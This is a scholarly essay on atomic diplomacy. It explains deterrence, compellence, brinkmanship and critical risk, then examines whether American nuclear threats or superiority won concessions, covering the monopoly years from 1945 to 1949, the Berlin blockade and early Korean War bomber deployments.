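# Atomic Diplomacy and the Coercive Value of Nuclear Superiority

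## What atomic diplomacy is and how to test whether a threat worked

Atomic diplomacy is the use of nuclear weapons, by threat, signal or mere possession, to gain political ends without detonating them. The United States alone had such weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. Nine states have them now, and several have tried to use their arsenals to win concessions, such as the withdrawal of troops from a city, the removal of missiles from an island, or a return to border talks. Scholars disagree about how much this has achieved. Some think the side with the larger arsenal tends to win a confrontation, while others think the side that cares more about the dispute wins. Still others doubt that nuclear weapons are much use except for protecting what a state already has.

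The definition leaves out the wartime use of the bomb. President Harry Truman's warning to Japan after Hiroshima, that more bombs would follow, is a borderline case because the United States had already dropped one. Downes and Glaser still count it in *Compelling with the Bomb*, a recent attempt to list every nuclear threat that came with a demand for change.

In atomic diplomacy, a government can state a nuclear threat, though it seldom does so in plain words. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, the Soviet premier Nikolai Bulganin wrote to the British prime minister and asked what position Britain would be in if stronger states attacked it with "rocket weapons". Downes and Glaser rank this question among the most explicit nuclear threats on record. A government can also signal without words, by deploying weapons or raising their readiness. The United States moved to DEFCON 2, its second-highest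 state of alert, in October 1962, and India moved nuclear-capable missiles into northern Punjab in the winter of 2001–02.

The remaining form is leverage from mere possession, where the opponent takes the arsenal into account although nobody mentions or moves it. Paul Nitze, an American official and strategist, argued in 1956 that the existence of atomic weapons would affect all future wars whether or not anyone used them again. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, the leading sceptics about nuclear coercion, think he assumed too much. In the passage that Downes and Glaser quote, Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that leaders who want nuclear weapons to matter in a crisis have to invoke them through an alert, a conspicuous deployment or a verbal threat. Every dispute that involves a nuclear state is evidence about nuclear coercion if Nitze was right, but very few are if Sechser and Fuhrmann are right.

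### Deterrence and compellence

Thomas Schelling, the American economist whose books of 1960 and 1966 supply most of the field's vocabulary, distinguished deterrence from compellence. A deterrent threat is meant to stop an opponent from doing something it has not yet done, while a compellent threat is meant to make an opponent change what it is doing or give something up. According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, the two differ in timing, initiative and monitoring. A side that wants to deter can set up its threat and wait indefinitely, leaving the opponent to decide whether to trigger it. A side that wants to compel has to move first, decide how long to wait, and then check whether the opponent has done enough.

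Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) collects four reasons from earlier writers. The compeller has to make the first move, which makes its threat less believable. Giving in invites further demands, whereas a state that heeds a deterrent threat gives up nothing that would tempt the threatener to demand more. Giving in is also humiliating because the target has to reverse itself publicly. Finally, people generally fight harder to avoid a loss than to secure an equal gain. All four reasons also apply to non-nuclear threats, but nuclear threats are surely the hardest to believe.

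Deterrence and compellence can be hard to tell apart. In the 1950s the United States threatened China to protect Taiwan, which looked like deterrence to Washington. Lebow and Stein, two critics of the early statistical work, pointed out that to Beijing it looked like compellence, an attempt to make China accept its own division. Sechser classifies such cases by material facts, regardless of anyone's view of the rightful order. A threat is compellent if it aims to change the situation on the ground and deterrent if it aims to preserve it. One drawback of this rule is that a state that seizes an island and then warns the previous owner not to retake it counts as a deterrer, which would seem wrong to the previous owner.

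A government's choice of words can also mislead, so its demand is a better guide to whether a threat is deterrent or compellent. In the Berlin crises of 1958 and 1961, the Soviet Union promised only to retaliate against a Western nuclear first strike, which sounds like deterrence. But it was demanding that Western forces leave the city, and it backed the demand with a long series of nuclear tests, so Downes and Glaser classify both crises as compellence.

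### The nuclear balance

The weight of a threat also depends on how the target could respond. In a nuclear monopoly, only one side in a dispute has nuclear weapons. Nuclear superiority is an advantage in nuclear forces over an opponent who also has them, and scholars disagree about how to measure it. Warhead counts are easy to compare, but they leave out how many weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. Under parity, neither side has a meaningful nuclear advantage.

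A state has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces can survive a first attack and still do unacceptable damage in reply. This does not require equal numbers. A state with a few hundred warheads on submarines may have a secure second strike against a rival with thousands. One side can therefore be numerically superior while both remain vulnerable to destruction, and most of the argument about nuclear coercion concerns such situations.

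### Brinkmanship

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he gave in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) modelled threats in general as a small game. The victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the answer or punish. Punishing usually hurts the threatener too, so once the victim has resisted, carrying out the threat looks irrational, and a victim who foresees this will resist. Ellsberg listed four ways to make the threat credible. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear to be irrational.

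A nuclear threat is extremely hard to make credible against an opponent with a secure second strike, because carrying it out amounts to suicide. Nobody would believe a promise to commit suicide over a city or an island. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell (2003) asks why the two arsenals don't simply cancel out if each side can destroy the other.

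Schelling's answer was that a government can threaten nuclear war without promising to start one. It can begin a confrontation that might lead to nuclear war, or refuse to end it. During a blockade or a limited war, an accident, a misread warning or a local commander's mistake could set off events that neither government fully controls. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and the use of such threats is known as brinkmanship.

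Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) explain why a strategist would want a threat of this diluted kind. A successful threat does not have to be carried out, but threats sometimes fail, and the threatened action can also happen by mistake. It is therefore prudent to use the smallest threat that will work. Since nobody can fight a tenth of a nuclear war, a strategist can reduce the threat by running a one-in-ten risk of a whole one.

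Both sides run that risk. At every stage, each must either give way or hold out a little longer at somewhat greater risk, hoping the other gives way first. Powell compares this to an auction in which the bids are levels of risk. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run only the risk set by the lower bid, because the danger stops rising when the first of them quits. Leaders don't have to be bold to do this. They may dread each further step and still take it because they dread backing down more. Powell objects to Richard Betts, who wrote a comprehensive study of nuclear crises, for describing Schelling's strategy as one of maximizing risk.

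The theory needs the danger to be real. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, a scholarly discussion of inadvertent war, traces brinkmanship to the assumption that such a war is a strong possibility. If leaders firmly control events, they have little shared risk to bargain with. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* raises a different doubt, that human emotions can bring chance into a crisis in ways that a model of calculating leaders does not predict. The danger would then be real but presumably harder to use in bargaining.

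### Critical risk

Resolve is the willingness to risk war rather than yield. Critical risk measures resolve as the highest probability of nuclear war that a side will accept before it prefers to yield.

Suppose that winning the dispute is worth V, that war costs C, and that yielding counts as zero. Let p be the probability that standing firm ends in war. A side that stands firm gains V with probability 1 − p and loses C with probability p, so it can expect

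(1 − p)V − pC.

Standing firm is the better choice as long as this comes to more than zero, that is, as long as V is greater than p(V + C). Dividing through gives the threshold:

p < V/(V + C).

Powell uses a slightly fuller formula, (w + s)/(w + d), where w is the value of prevailing, d is the loss from disaster and s is the loss from submitting. Setting s to zero gives the version above.

The figures in this table are invented, and only their proportions matter.

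| Side (all figures invented) | Value of winning, V | Cost of war, C | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger side, facing a weak arsenal | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Weaker side, facing a strong arsenal | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| The same weaker side with more at stake | 110 | 990 | 10% |
| Side with the larger arsenal, both able to destroy each other | 10 | 1,000 | 0.99% |
| Side with the smaller arsenal, both able to destroy each other | 10 | 1,100 | 0.90% |

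In the first pairing, both sides value the prize equally, but war would hurt the weaker side eleven times as much. The weaker side prefers to yield once the risk of war passes 1%, while the stronger side would accept a risk of up to 10%. Superiority helps a great deal here. Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) builds on brinkmanship theory in this way to argue that the superior side should win more often. But if the weaker side's stake also becomes eleven times as large, rising from 10 to 110, its critical risk rises to 10% and the stronger side loses its advantage.

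The last two rows describe two states that could each ruin the other. One would still suffer more, but their thresholds differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The side with the smaller arsenal would only have to value the prize at 11 instead of 10 for the thresholds to be equal. The formula alone therefore cannot settle whether arsenals or stakes matter more. That depends on whether leaders in a given crisis saw the costs of war as 90 against 990 or as 1,000 against 1,100, which has to be established from evidence.

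A side's critical risk also depends on how much it loses by yielding. If the weaker side in the first pairing loses 10 by yielding instead of nothing, its critical risk under Powell's fuller formula doubles from 1% to 2%. This is one way to explain why compellence is hard, since demanding a public retreat makes yielding worse for the target and so makes it more willing to hold out.

All of this assumes, for simplicity, that a side that stands firm wins unless war breaks out. Real opponents may stand firm too, and a government that does not know how long the other side will hold out should stop well short of its critical risk. In Powell's example, a state with a critical risk of 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5% when each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10% or lower.

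The formula also omits ordinary military strength. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, concedes that standard accounts of brinkmanship do so largely by assumption. In his revised model, using more force improves a side's chances but also raises the danger of nuclear war. One result is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* likewise treats conventional forces as shaping both the balance of power and the nuclear risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can ease the trade-off if it has a limited conventional operation that would succeed without crossing the thresholds it wants to respect. A historical concession to a nuclear-armed state may therefore owe more to that state's conventional forces than to its nuclear weapons.

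### Why the crises on record are a skewed sample

If each side knew the other's critical risk, there would be no nuclear crises. The less resolute side would see that it would eventually have to back down, so it would do so immediately to avoid the danger. Powell concludes that crises arise only when there is uncertainty about which side is more resolute.

This makes the historical record hard to use. We can study only the crises in which neither side gave way earlier, a distortion called a selection effect. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) explain that a state that escalates a crisis has already taken the defender's visible characteristics into account. Most governments that would have backed down when facing a larger arsenal have done so by then, or never started the dispute. The remaining states tend to be well matched in strength and commitment, so, as Downes and Glaser argue, neither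 arsenals nor stakes will predict which of them wins. They make an exception for threats that come as a surprise, where the arsenal should directly affect the outcome. When Japan chose to fight on in 1945, it had not considered the atomic bomb because it did not know that the Americans had one.

### Five tests

A concession that follows a threat may not have been caused by it. Sechser's rules for building his dataset, and the notes that Downes and Glaser attach to their cases, suggest five questions to ask about any episode.

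1. *Was there a demand, with a nuclear threat behind it?* Either part can be missing. In the 1990s the United States and its allies made demands of Haiti and Yugoslavia with only conventional force behind them. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied fifty compellent threats by nuclear-armed states, and Downes and Glaser find a nuclear threat in six.

2. *Did it reach the target?* The target has to receive the threat and grasp what it is for. An envoy will do: Sechser includes the warning that Robert Kennedy gave the Soviet ambassador in October 1962, because Moscow clearly believed that the president stood behind it. The American nuclear alert of October 1969 did much worse. Richard Nixon hoped it would lead Moscow to press North Vietnam for a settlement, but he never tied it clearly to that demand, and Soviet leaders had to guess at its purpose.

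3. *Do the target's records show that it mattered?* Memoirs from the threatening side are weak evidence, since a leader who made a threat has every reason to credit it afterwards. Minutes and cables from the other capital are better. They are not perfect, because few governments care to write down that they gave way out of fear.

4. *Do other causes explain the outcome?* Britain and France did withdraw from Suez after Bulganin's letters. Downes and Glaser nevertheless count the threat as a failure, because the two governments very likely left for other reasons.

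5. *What did the threatener give in return?* A target that complies after receiving something has made a trade, and the threat can claim only part of the credit. In the Cuban crisis Downes and Glaser judge that both sides achieved some success.

The answers will often be matters of degree, particularly on the third and fourth questions, where archives are incomplete and governments act from several motives at once. Leverage from mere possession is a separate problem, because a silent concession, which a state makes in anticipation of an opponent's power, comes before any demand or threat and so fails the first test by definition. Evidence for it has to come from officials who gave ground or shelved a plan and recorded at the time that they did so because of what the other side's weapons might later allow it to demand.

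## The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

If merely possessing the bomb could win concessions, the United States had its best chance in the weeks after Hiroshima. It owned the world's only atomic weapons and had just shown that it would use them. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes went to London to negotiate peace treaties with Germany's former allies, expecting the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with.

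### Byrnes in London

The evidence for this expectation comes mainly from two of Byrnes's colleagues. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Byrnes was counting on "the presence of the bomb in his pocket" to get him through the conference. John McCloy, Stimson's assistant secretary, got the same impression from a long talk with Byrnes. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, considers this evidence unambiguous, since Byrnes had no reason to mislead two men who opposed his tactics. But Byrnes apparently had no precise plan for exploiting the bomb and seems to have assumed that its existence was enough of a threat.

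The United States and Britain refused to discuss treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until those countries reorganised their pro-Soviet governments on a broader democratic basis. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, would not agree to this. He also wanted a Soviet share in running occupied Japan and a trusteeship over Tripolitania, part of Italy's former colony of Libya.

According to informal American notes, Molotov himself brought up the bomb on 13 September, when he asked Byrnes whether he had one in his side pocket. Byrnes answered that Southerners "carry our artillery in our hip pocket", and that if Molotov didn't stop stalling, Byrnes would pull out an atomic bomb and let him have it. Molotov and the interpreter laughed. A few days later Molotov remarked that Byrnes had two advantages he could not match, eloquence and the atomic bomb. He even staged a scene in which he let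 slip that the Soviet Union had the bomb too, and an associate hustled him out of the room.

Byrnes's reply was a feeble threat. Its only demand was that Molotov get down to work, and both men treated it as a joke. Molotov was plainly thinking about the bomb, but he gave up nothing on Romania or Bulgaria, and the conference broke up on 2 October without even a final communiqué. OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, describes Byrnes as returning home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. But he did not conclude that the United States should offer to share control of it. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), he argued on 10 October that any international discussion of the bomb's future should wait until the powers had seen whether they could work out "a decent peace".

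### Stimson's warning and Stalin's telegrams

On the day the conference opened, Stimson warned Truman that the problem of the bomb virtually dominated relations with the Soviet Union (*Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*). He wrote that Soviet suspicion and distrust would grow if American diplomats kept negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip".

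Stimson wanted the United States to make Moscow a direct offer to stop work on atomic weapons if the Soviet Union did the same. The United States might also impound its existing bombs if the two sides agreed to ban their use in war. Otherwise, he expected a secret and rather desperate arms race. When the cabinet took up the proposal on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, the discussion turned to whether the United States should share atomic secrets, which about 70 percent of the public opposed. Truman told Stimson that he agreed with him but never fully committed to the plan.

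*The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov 1999) documents the Soviet side by quoting at length from telegrams between Stalin and Molotov. Stalin supervised his delegation daily from a distance. On 12 September he told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania, and the next day he added that they need not fear a conference that ended without major decisions. On 27 September he warned that the Allies were trying to break Molotov's will and demanded "complete adamancy", even if the Americans offered concessions of their own. Stalin wrote that if the conference failed, the failure would be Byrnes's and they should not grieve over it. Molotov was readier to trade, and replied that if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan, the Soviet side should make a deal.

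In a telegram to Molotov and three other Soviet leaders on 9 December, Stalin claimed that firmness had won the struggle in Bulgaria. From this he concluded that those who gave in to intimidation would achieve nothing serious with the United States and Britain, and that the right policy was one of "tenacity and steadfastness".

None of these telegrams mentions the bomb, but Pechatnov thinks Stalin saw toughness as the best way to devalue the new American weapon. Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, agrees that Stalin feared seeming weak and inviting further pressure. Some evidence from the time supports this reading. On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned the small Soviet atomic project into a crash programme. In November the American ambassador in Moscow, Averell Harriman, reported that the bomb must have revived an old Soviet feeling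 of insecurity, and that this partly explained Molotov's aggressiveness in London.

But Stalin had other reasons to be stubborn. He wanted friendly governments on his western border, he resented being excluded from the control of Japan, and he was angry that Molotov had let France and China join discussions of treaties that did not concern them. He might have behaved much the same without Hiroshima. The telegrams do show that he believed giving in would bring more demands, which is one of the reasons Sechser lists for thinking that compellence is difficult. A leader who believes this has the most reason to resist when his opponent looks strongest.

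### Alperovitz and Bernstein

Historians have argued about these months since Gar Alperovitz published *Atomic Diplomacy* in 1965. He claimed that the bomb shaped American policy towards Moscow even before it was ready. In his account, Truman's government put off confronting Stalin until it had the weapon, then took a harder line, hoping to loosen the Soviet hold on Eastern Europe.

Bernstein accepts a good deal of this. He thinks the bomb made the Americans less willing to compromise by the time of the Potsdam conference in July 1945. Without it, he argues, they would probably have been more conciliatory after the war and might reluctantly have accepted Soviet dominance in Eastern Europe. He also argues that the Americans practised atomic diplomacy even though nobody made an explicit threat. In a radio address on 9 August, Truman called the United States a trustee of the new force and said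 that no single power should have the Balkan countries as its sphere of influence. Bernstein reads this as an implicit threat to roll back Soviet influence. His reading depends on linking two parts of the speech, though a suspicious listener in Moscow could easily have made the same connection.

Bernstein argues that impressing the Soviet Union was a secondary aim, a bonus that reinforced decisions the Americans had made for other reasons. He also faults many studies for starting with Truman and missing the policy he inherited from Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt had kept the project secret from the Soviet Union and agreed with Winston Churchill in 1944 to go on doing so. His scientific adviser, Vannevar Bush, complained that Roosevelt seemed to think the United States and Britain could keep the bomb to themselves and "control the peace of the world".

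Bernstein also doubts that the bomb was much use as a threat. On 5 October 1945 Truman told his budget director, Harold Smith, that he worried about demobilising too fast. Smith reminded him that he had an atomic bomb in reserve. "Yes," Truman answered, "but I am not sure it can ever be used." Bernstein presumes he meant that Americans would not tolerate dropping it on the Soviet Union unless the Soviets attacked Western Europe or the United States. Few Americans cared enough about Romania or Bulgaria to fight for them, and Stalin could work that out without spies.

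Alperovitz and Bernstein can both be right about American intentions even if the bomb won nothing. Bulgaria is the most promising candidate for an actual gain. In August 1945 the Bulgarian authorities postponed an election and then allowed non-communists a larger place on the ticket. Bernstein thinks the bomb may have helped to cause this, but he has no Soviet document connecting the two. The gain did not last, and pro-Soviet forces prevailed in the elections that autumn. At a conference in Moscow in December, the Soviets agreed to small changes in the Bulgarian and Romanian governments, which opened the way for Western recognition of both. Pechatnov reports that the Kremlin considered the bargain favourable.

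### The Baruch Plan and Iran

The Moscow conference also agreed to set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy. In June 1946 the American delegate to the commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to control dangerous atomic work in every country, with inspections and with penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. It was trying to trade a temporary monopoly for a permanent settlement in which nobody else built the bomb. Moscow objected to the order of the steps, since the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection and forgo its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The negotiations failed, and both countries continued their atomic weapons programs.

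Soviet troops stayed in Iran beyond the agreed withdrawal date of 2 March 1946, but they had all left by May. Truman later claimed that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum. If he did, and if the ultimatum relied on the bomb, Iran would be the clearest success of the American nuclear monopoly.

Historians' accounts do not support the claim of an American ultimatum over Iran. Holloway concludes that Truman issued no explicit nuclear threats against the Soviet Union. Avey's *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of Soviet behavior during the monopoly, mentions no ultimatum in its account of the crisis. In Avey's account, Iran sought American support and complained to the United Nations, and the Soviet troops then withdrew. Moscow had also reached an oil agreement with Iran, so it had some reason to think it would gain something by withdrawing. Without a documented threat, the episode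 cannot count as a success for nuclear compellence. It may still be an example of Soviet caution, because Stalin did not send his troops back in when Iran later went back on the oil agreement.

### How much force stood behind the monopoly

The American arsenal was small for most of these years, and very few aircraft could deliver it. The warhead and yield figures below, which Avey reproduces, come from a 1994 estimate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

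| Year | Warheads | Total yield (megatons) | Bombers able to carry them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | Avey gives no count |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | about 30–35 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | about 30–35 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | about 30–35 until the middle of the year |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | Avey gives no count |

The fifty warheads of 1948 together had about a twelfth of the explosive power of a single device the United States tested in 1954. The bombers were specially equipped B-29s, all in one group at Roswell, New Mexico, and could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. Newer aircraft began to arrive in June 1948. One of them, the B-36, could fly from the United States to the Soviet Union without refuelling, but at first the air force had few B-36s and little experience operating them.

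The force was even weaker than these figures indicate. A crew of thirty-nine needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and in mid-1948 the assembly teams could prepare only two per day, so the whole stockpile would have taken twenty-five days. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target. The typical miss in 303 runs was 10,100 feet, or about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to be effective.

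American planners did not expect such a force to win a war by itself. A committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Although the Soviet Union could not retaliate against American cities, the Red Army could have overrun most of continental Europe, including the territory that the United States most wanted to protect. Western forces there could muster about ten divisions in March 1949, against some 30 to 35 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe and another 135 to 140 in the Soviet Union.

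Stalin probably had a fair idea of all this. The historian Vojtech Mastny, whom Avey cites, believes that Soviet intelligence had accurate information on the number of American bombs. Stalin said in 1949 that America was less ready to attack than the Soviet Union was to repel an attack. He still had good reason to fear a war. Avey points out that an American atomic offensive before 1949 would have been no more destructive than the German invasion of 1941, but that Soviet leaders would have taken little comfort from this. American factories could also have kept making bombs throughout the war, and the Soviet Union had no means of stopping them.

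### The Berlin blockade

The monopoly's most serious test came in Berlin. The city lay more than a hundred miles inside the Soviet occupation zone of Germany, and American, British and French forces each held a sector there. In June 1948 the three Western powers agreed to create a West German state and announced a new currency for their zones. Soviet leaders saw this as the start of a hostile bloc that would include German industry. By 24 June Soviet forces had cut the road, rail and water routes to the Western sectors.

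Stalin hoped the blockade of Berlin would make the West reconsider its plans for Germany or, failing that, leave the city. He had told East German communists in March that together "perhaps we can kick them out". The blockade was compellence by a state without nuclear weapons against the only state that had them. On simple deterrence reasoning, Stalin should at least have waited for his own bomb, which his scientists tested fourteen months after the blockade began. He evidently thought the stakes were too high to wait. Molotov said on the eve of the blockade that losing in Germany would mean having lost the last war.

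*To Save a City* (Miller 1998), a US Air Force history of the crisis, traces the idea of responding with bombers to the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, who suggested on 26 June that heavy bombers would show the Soviets that the West was serious. Truman approved the move two days later, and the British cabinet agreed on 13 July. Some sixty B-29s landed in Britain on 17 and 18 July for what the air force described as thirty days of temporary duty, which it later extended to sixty days and then to ninety.

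B-29s had dropped both atomic bombs on Japan, so sending them to Europe during the Berlin blockade hinted at a nuclear threat. But none of the aircraft sent could carry an atomic bomb, and the United States sent no atomic weapons. The B-29s that could carry one all belonged to the Roswell group, which sent none to Europe until July 1949, after the blockade had ended. Holloway calls the deployment the most overt use of the bomb in support of American foreign policy in these years, and sees it as a signal that the United States would defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. Avey thinks the Americans made little effort to exert pressure with it. They tied no public demand to the aircraft, and the deployment was at most an implicit nuclear threat. Truman nevertheless sent B-29s to Britain again, and to Guam, after war broke out in Korea in 1950.

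According to Miller, Soviet intelligence reported the arrival of both bomber groups, but it remains unclear whether Soviet leaders knew that the planes could not deliver atomic weapons. Avey thinks they probably did, but that it may not have mattered because they already assumed that the United States would use atomic bombs in a war and would base its aircraft in Britain to do so. The dates support him, since the Politburo held its only military discussion of the crisis on 30 June, more than two weeks before the bombers arrived. That discussion concerned anti-aircraft defence, particularly around Moscow. If atomic weapons influenced Soviet conduct in Berlin, the stockpile in the United States was a likelier cause than the bombers in Britain.

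The airlift is a much more obvious reason the blockade failed. Over fifteen months, American and British aircraft delivered 2.3 million tons of cargo to Berlin, whose Western sectors held about two million people. At first almost nobody expected this to work. The American military governor, General Lucius Clay, told the city's mayor-elect that he might be the craziest man in the world for trying it. Soviet officials remembered that Germany's air force had failed to supply its army at Stalingrad, and some of them celebrated when the blockade began. By the spring of 1949 the airlift had removed the pressure Stalin was relying on. He lifted the blockade in May in return for little more than another foreign ministers' meeting, and the creation of the West German state went ahead.

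Yet the airlift succeeded partly because Stalin allowed it to. His forces could have jammed the radars or sent up fighters, but they did neither, and Soviet officers kept helping to manage the air traffic from a joint safety centre in Berlin. Pilots faced searchlights and warnings of gunnery practice that mostly never took place. The American commander of the airlift, General William Tunner, dismissed most of the Soviet actions as "silly and childish stunts". The Soviets also let the Western sectors trade with the surrounding zone, and an American intelligence office judged in October 1948 that this trade still met most of the sectors' needs.

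Avey treats this restraint as evidence that the monopoly mattered, but there are other explanations. The four powers had guaranteed the air corridors in writing in 1945, but had no such agreement on Western access by road and rail. Stopping the aircraft would also have required the Soviets to start the fighting, whereas blocking the roads left the West to decide whether to use force. The trade continued partly because the Soviet zone needed it and could not fully seal its boundary.

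Its nuclear monopoly did not make the United States willing to risk war over Berlin. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor in Germany, wanted to send an armed convoy up the autobahn to the blockaded city and was sure the Soviets were bluffing. His British counterpart told him it would start a war, and the secretary of the army, Kenneth Royall, instructed him to do nothing that risked one. The Joint Chiefs thought a convoy impractical. The American and Soviet governments both preferred methods that left the other side to fire first.

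### Whether the monopoly made Stalin cautious

There is a strong case that the United States gained nothing from its monopoly if only compellence counts as a gain. The Soviet Union kept its hold on Romania and Bulgaria, refused the Baruch Plan, blockaded Berlin and built its own bomb. No Soviet document from these episodes shows Stalin giving something up because of an American nuclear threat.

Avey, by contrast, argues that the monopoly limited what Stalin was willing to try. He reasons that the stronger a non-nuclear state's army, the more its nuclear-armed opponent stands to gain by using the bomb against it. Stalin therefore had to keep each dispute small enough that the Americans would never feel driven to use theirs. In Avey's view, this explains why Stalin tested Western reactions with minor harassment before the full blockade, chose an isolated city, made no preparations for a wider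 war and accepted defeat when the airlift worked.

There is good evidence that Stalin feared the bomb. Although he said publicly in September 1946 that atomic bombs were "meant to frighten those with weak nerves", he privately called the bomb a "powerful thing", and in 1950 he worried that even a few bombs could destroy Moscow. Andrei Gromyko, a Soviet diplomat and later foreign minister, recalled that the news of the bomb left the General Staff with "their heads in their hands" over what ten or fifteen bombs could do to Soviet cities. At a Kremlin banquet in December 1945, Molotov jokingly invited an American scientist to produce an atomic bomb from his waistcoat pocket. Stalin cut him short and said the matter was too serious to joke about.

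Stalin also retreated several times. In August 1945 he asked for an occupation zone in Japan, and when Truman refused, the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to go near the northern island of Hokkaido. In 1946 he pressed Turkey for control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean, but dropped the demand after Turkey refused with American and British backing. He restrained the communists in Greece and, until 1947, those in France and Italy.

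It is hard to connect this fear to the retreats. The order about Hokkaido gave avoiding conflict with the allies as its reason and did not mention the bomb. Avey admits that he has no direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when they made their decisions on Berlin. Even without the bomb, Stalin would have had good reason to avoid fighting the United States, which was far richer and had lost far less in the war. He also retreated mostly in disputes over places his army did not hold, and conceded little where it did, as in Romania, Bulgaria and eastern Germany. Iran is the main exception, but good evidence about his motives there is lacking.

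Holloway's judgement is probably the fairest. He thinks the bomb made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, because he feared that concessions would look like submission. If so, the monopoly helped to deter war but made compellence harder. Holloway adds that the bomb had a benefit that didn't depend on Soviet concessions, because it gave the Americans the confidence to commit themselves to defending Western Europe, which they did in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb that August. Stalin said afterwards that if the test had come a year or eighteen months later, the Soviet people might have had a bomb "tested" on them.

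## Korea and the armistice of 1953

The two sides in the Korean War signed an armistice on 27 July 1953, six months after President Dwight Eisenhower took office. In January 1956 his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said in *Life* magazine that he had given China an "unmistakable warning" that the United States would use nuclear weapons against it unless the armistice talks made rapid progress. Dulles thought it "a pretty fair inference" that the warning had worked.

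If Dulles was right, the United States achieved in Korea the success in nuclear compellence that it had not achieved during its years of monopoly. China had no nuclear weapons in 1953. Its Soviet ally did, but the Americans were far ahead. When the war began in June 1950, the United States had nearly three hundred atomic bombs and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them. The Soviet Union could reach American cities only by sending bombers on one-way flights or smuggling bombs into harbours on merchant ships.

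Dulles had made a similar claim in private in December 1953, at a meeting with Eisenhower and Winston Churchill in Bermuda. He told them that the main reason for the armistice was American readiness for a much more intense war, and that the United States had already sent to the region the means of delivering atomic weapons and did not mind the Chinese finding out. *The Use and Misuse of History*, Aoqi Wu's essay in The Diplomat, quotes these remarks and draws on Chinese and Soviet documents. Eisenhower implied in his memoirs that agreement came after the United States hinted that it would "move decisively without inhibition in our use of weapons".

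In *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War*, Dingman (1988) tested these claims against the papers of the generals, diplomats and atomic officials involved. He points out that Dulles was answering partisan critics at the start of an election year. The story also drew attention away from Harry Truman, who had sent the bombers and bombs that Dingman considers the war's serious nuclear signals.

### Bombers to Britain and Guam, 1950

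American officials entered the Korean War believing that the B-29 flights to Britain during the Berlin blockade had worked. According to Dingman, they had doubted this in the summer of 1948 and grew more confident as they forgot the details.

On 25 June 1950, at his first meeting with advisers about the war, Truman asked General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, whether American aircraft could knock out Soviet bases near Korea. Vandenberg said they could if they used atomic bombs. Truman ordered plans for an atomic attack in case the Soviet Union entered the war, but he would not threaten one openly. On 7 July the director of the Central Intelligence Agency proposed asking the United Nations to approve the use of the bomb, and Truman declined.

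Four days later he approved sending B-29s to Britain with every component of their atomic bombs except the nuclear cores. The move put the aircraft closer to Soviet targets and might remind Moscow of American strength. Secretary of State Dean Acheson also wanted to show the British that the United States meant to prevail, because he worried that they would promote a settlement that required American forces to leave Korea. The British cabinet agreed on condition that both governments make the flights look routine, which must have weakened the warning to Moscow.

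By the end of July, North Korean troops had driven the Americans into a corner of the peninsula around the port of Pusan, and Chinese forces were gathering opposite Taiwan. Truman sent ten more nuclear-capable B-29s to Guam, again without the nuclear cores for their bombs. The *New York Times* reported the move almost at once, and Dingman suspects that Acheson leaked it so that Beijing would find out. No detailed record of Truman's reasons survives, but Dingman thinks Truman may have hoped to deter China from acting in Korea or against Taiwan, and to blunt Republican attacks on his handling of the war.

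China did not invade Taiwan, but in August its best troops began preparing to fight in Korea. The B-29s returned to the United States before those troops crossed the Yalu River that autumn. Dingman can't establish that Chinese or Soviet intelligence ever understood the bombers' purpose, and he finds no sign that the bombers changed either government's plans.

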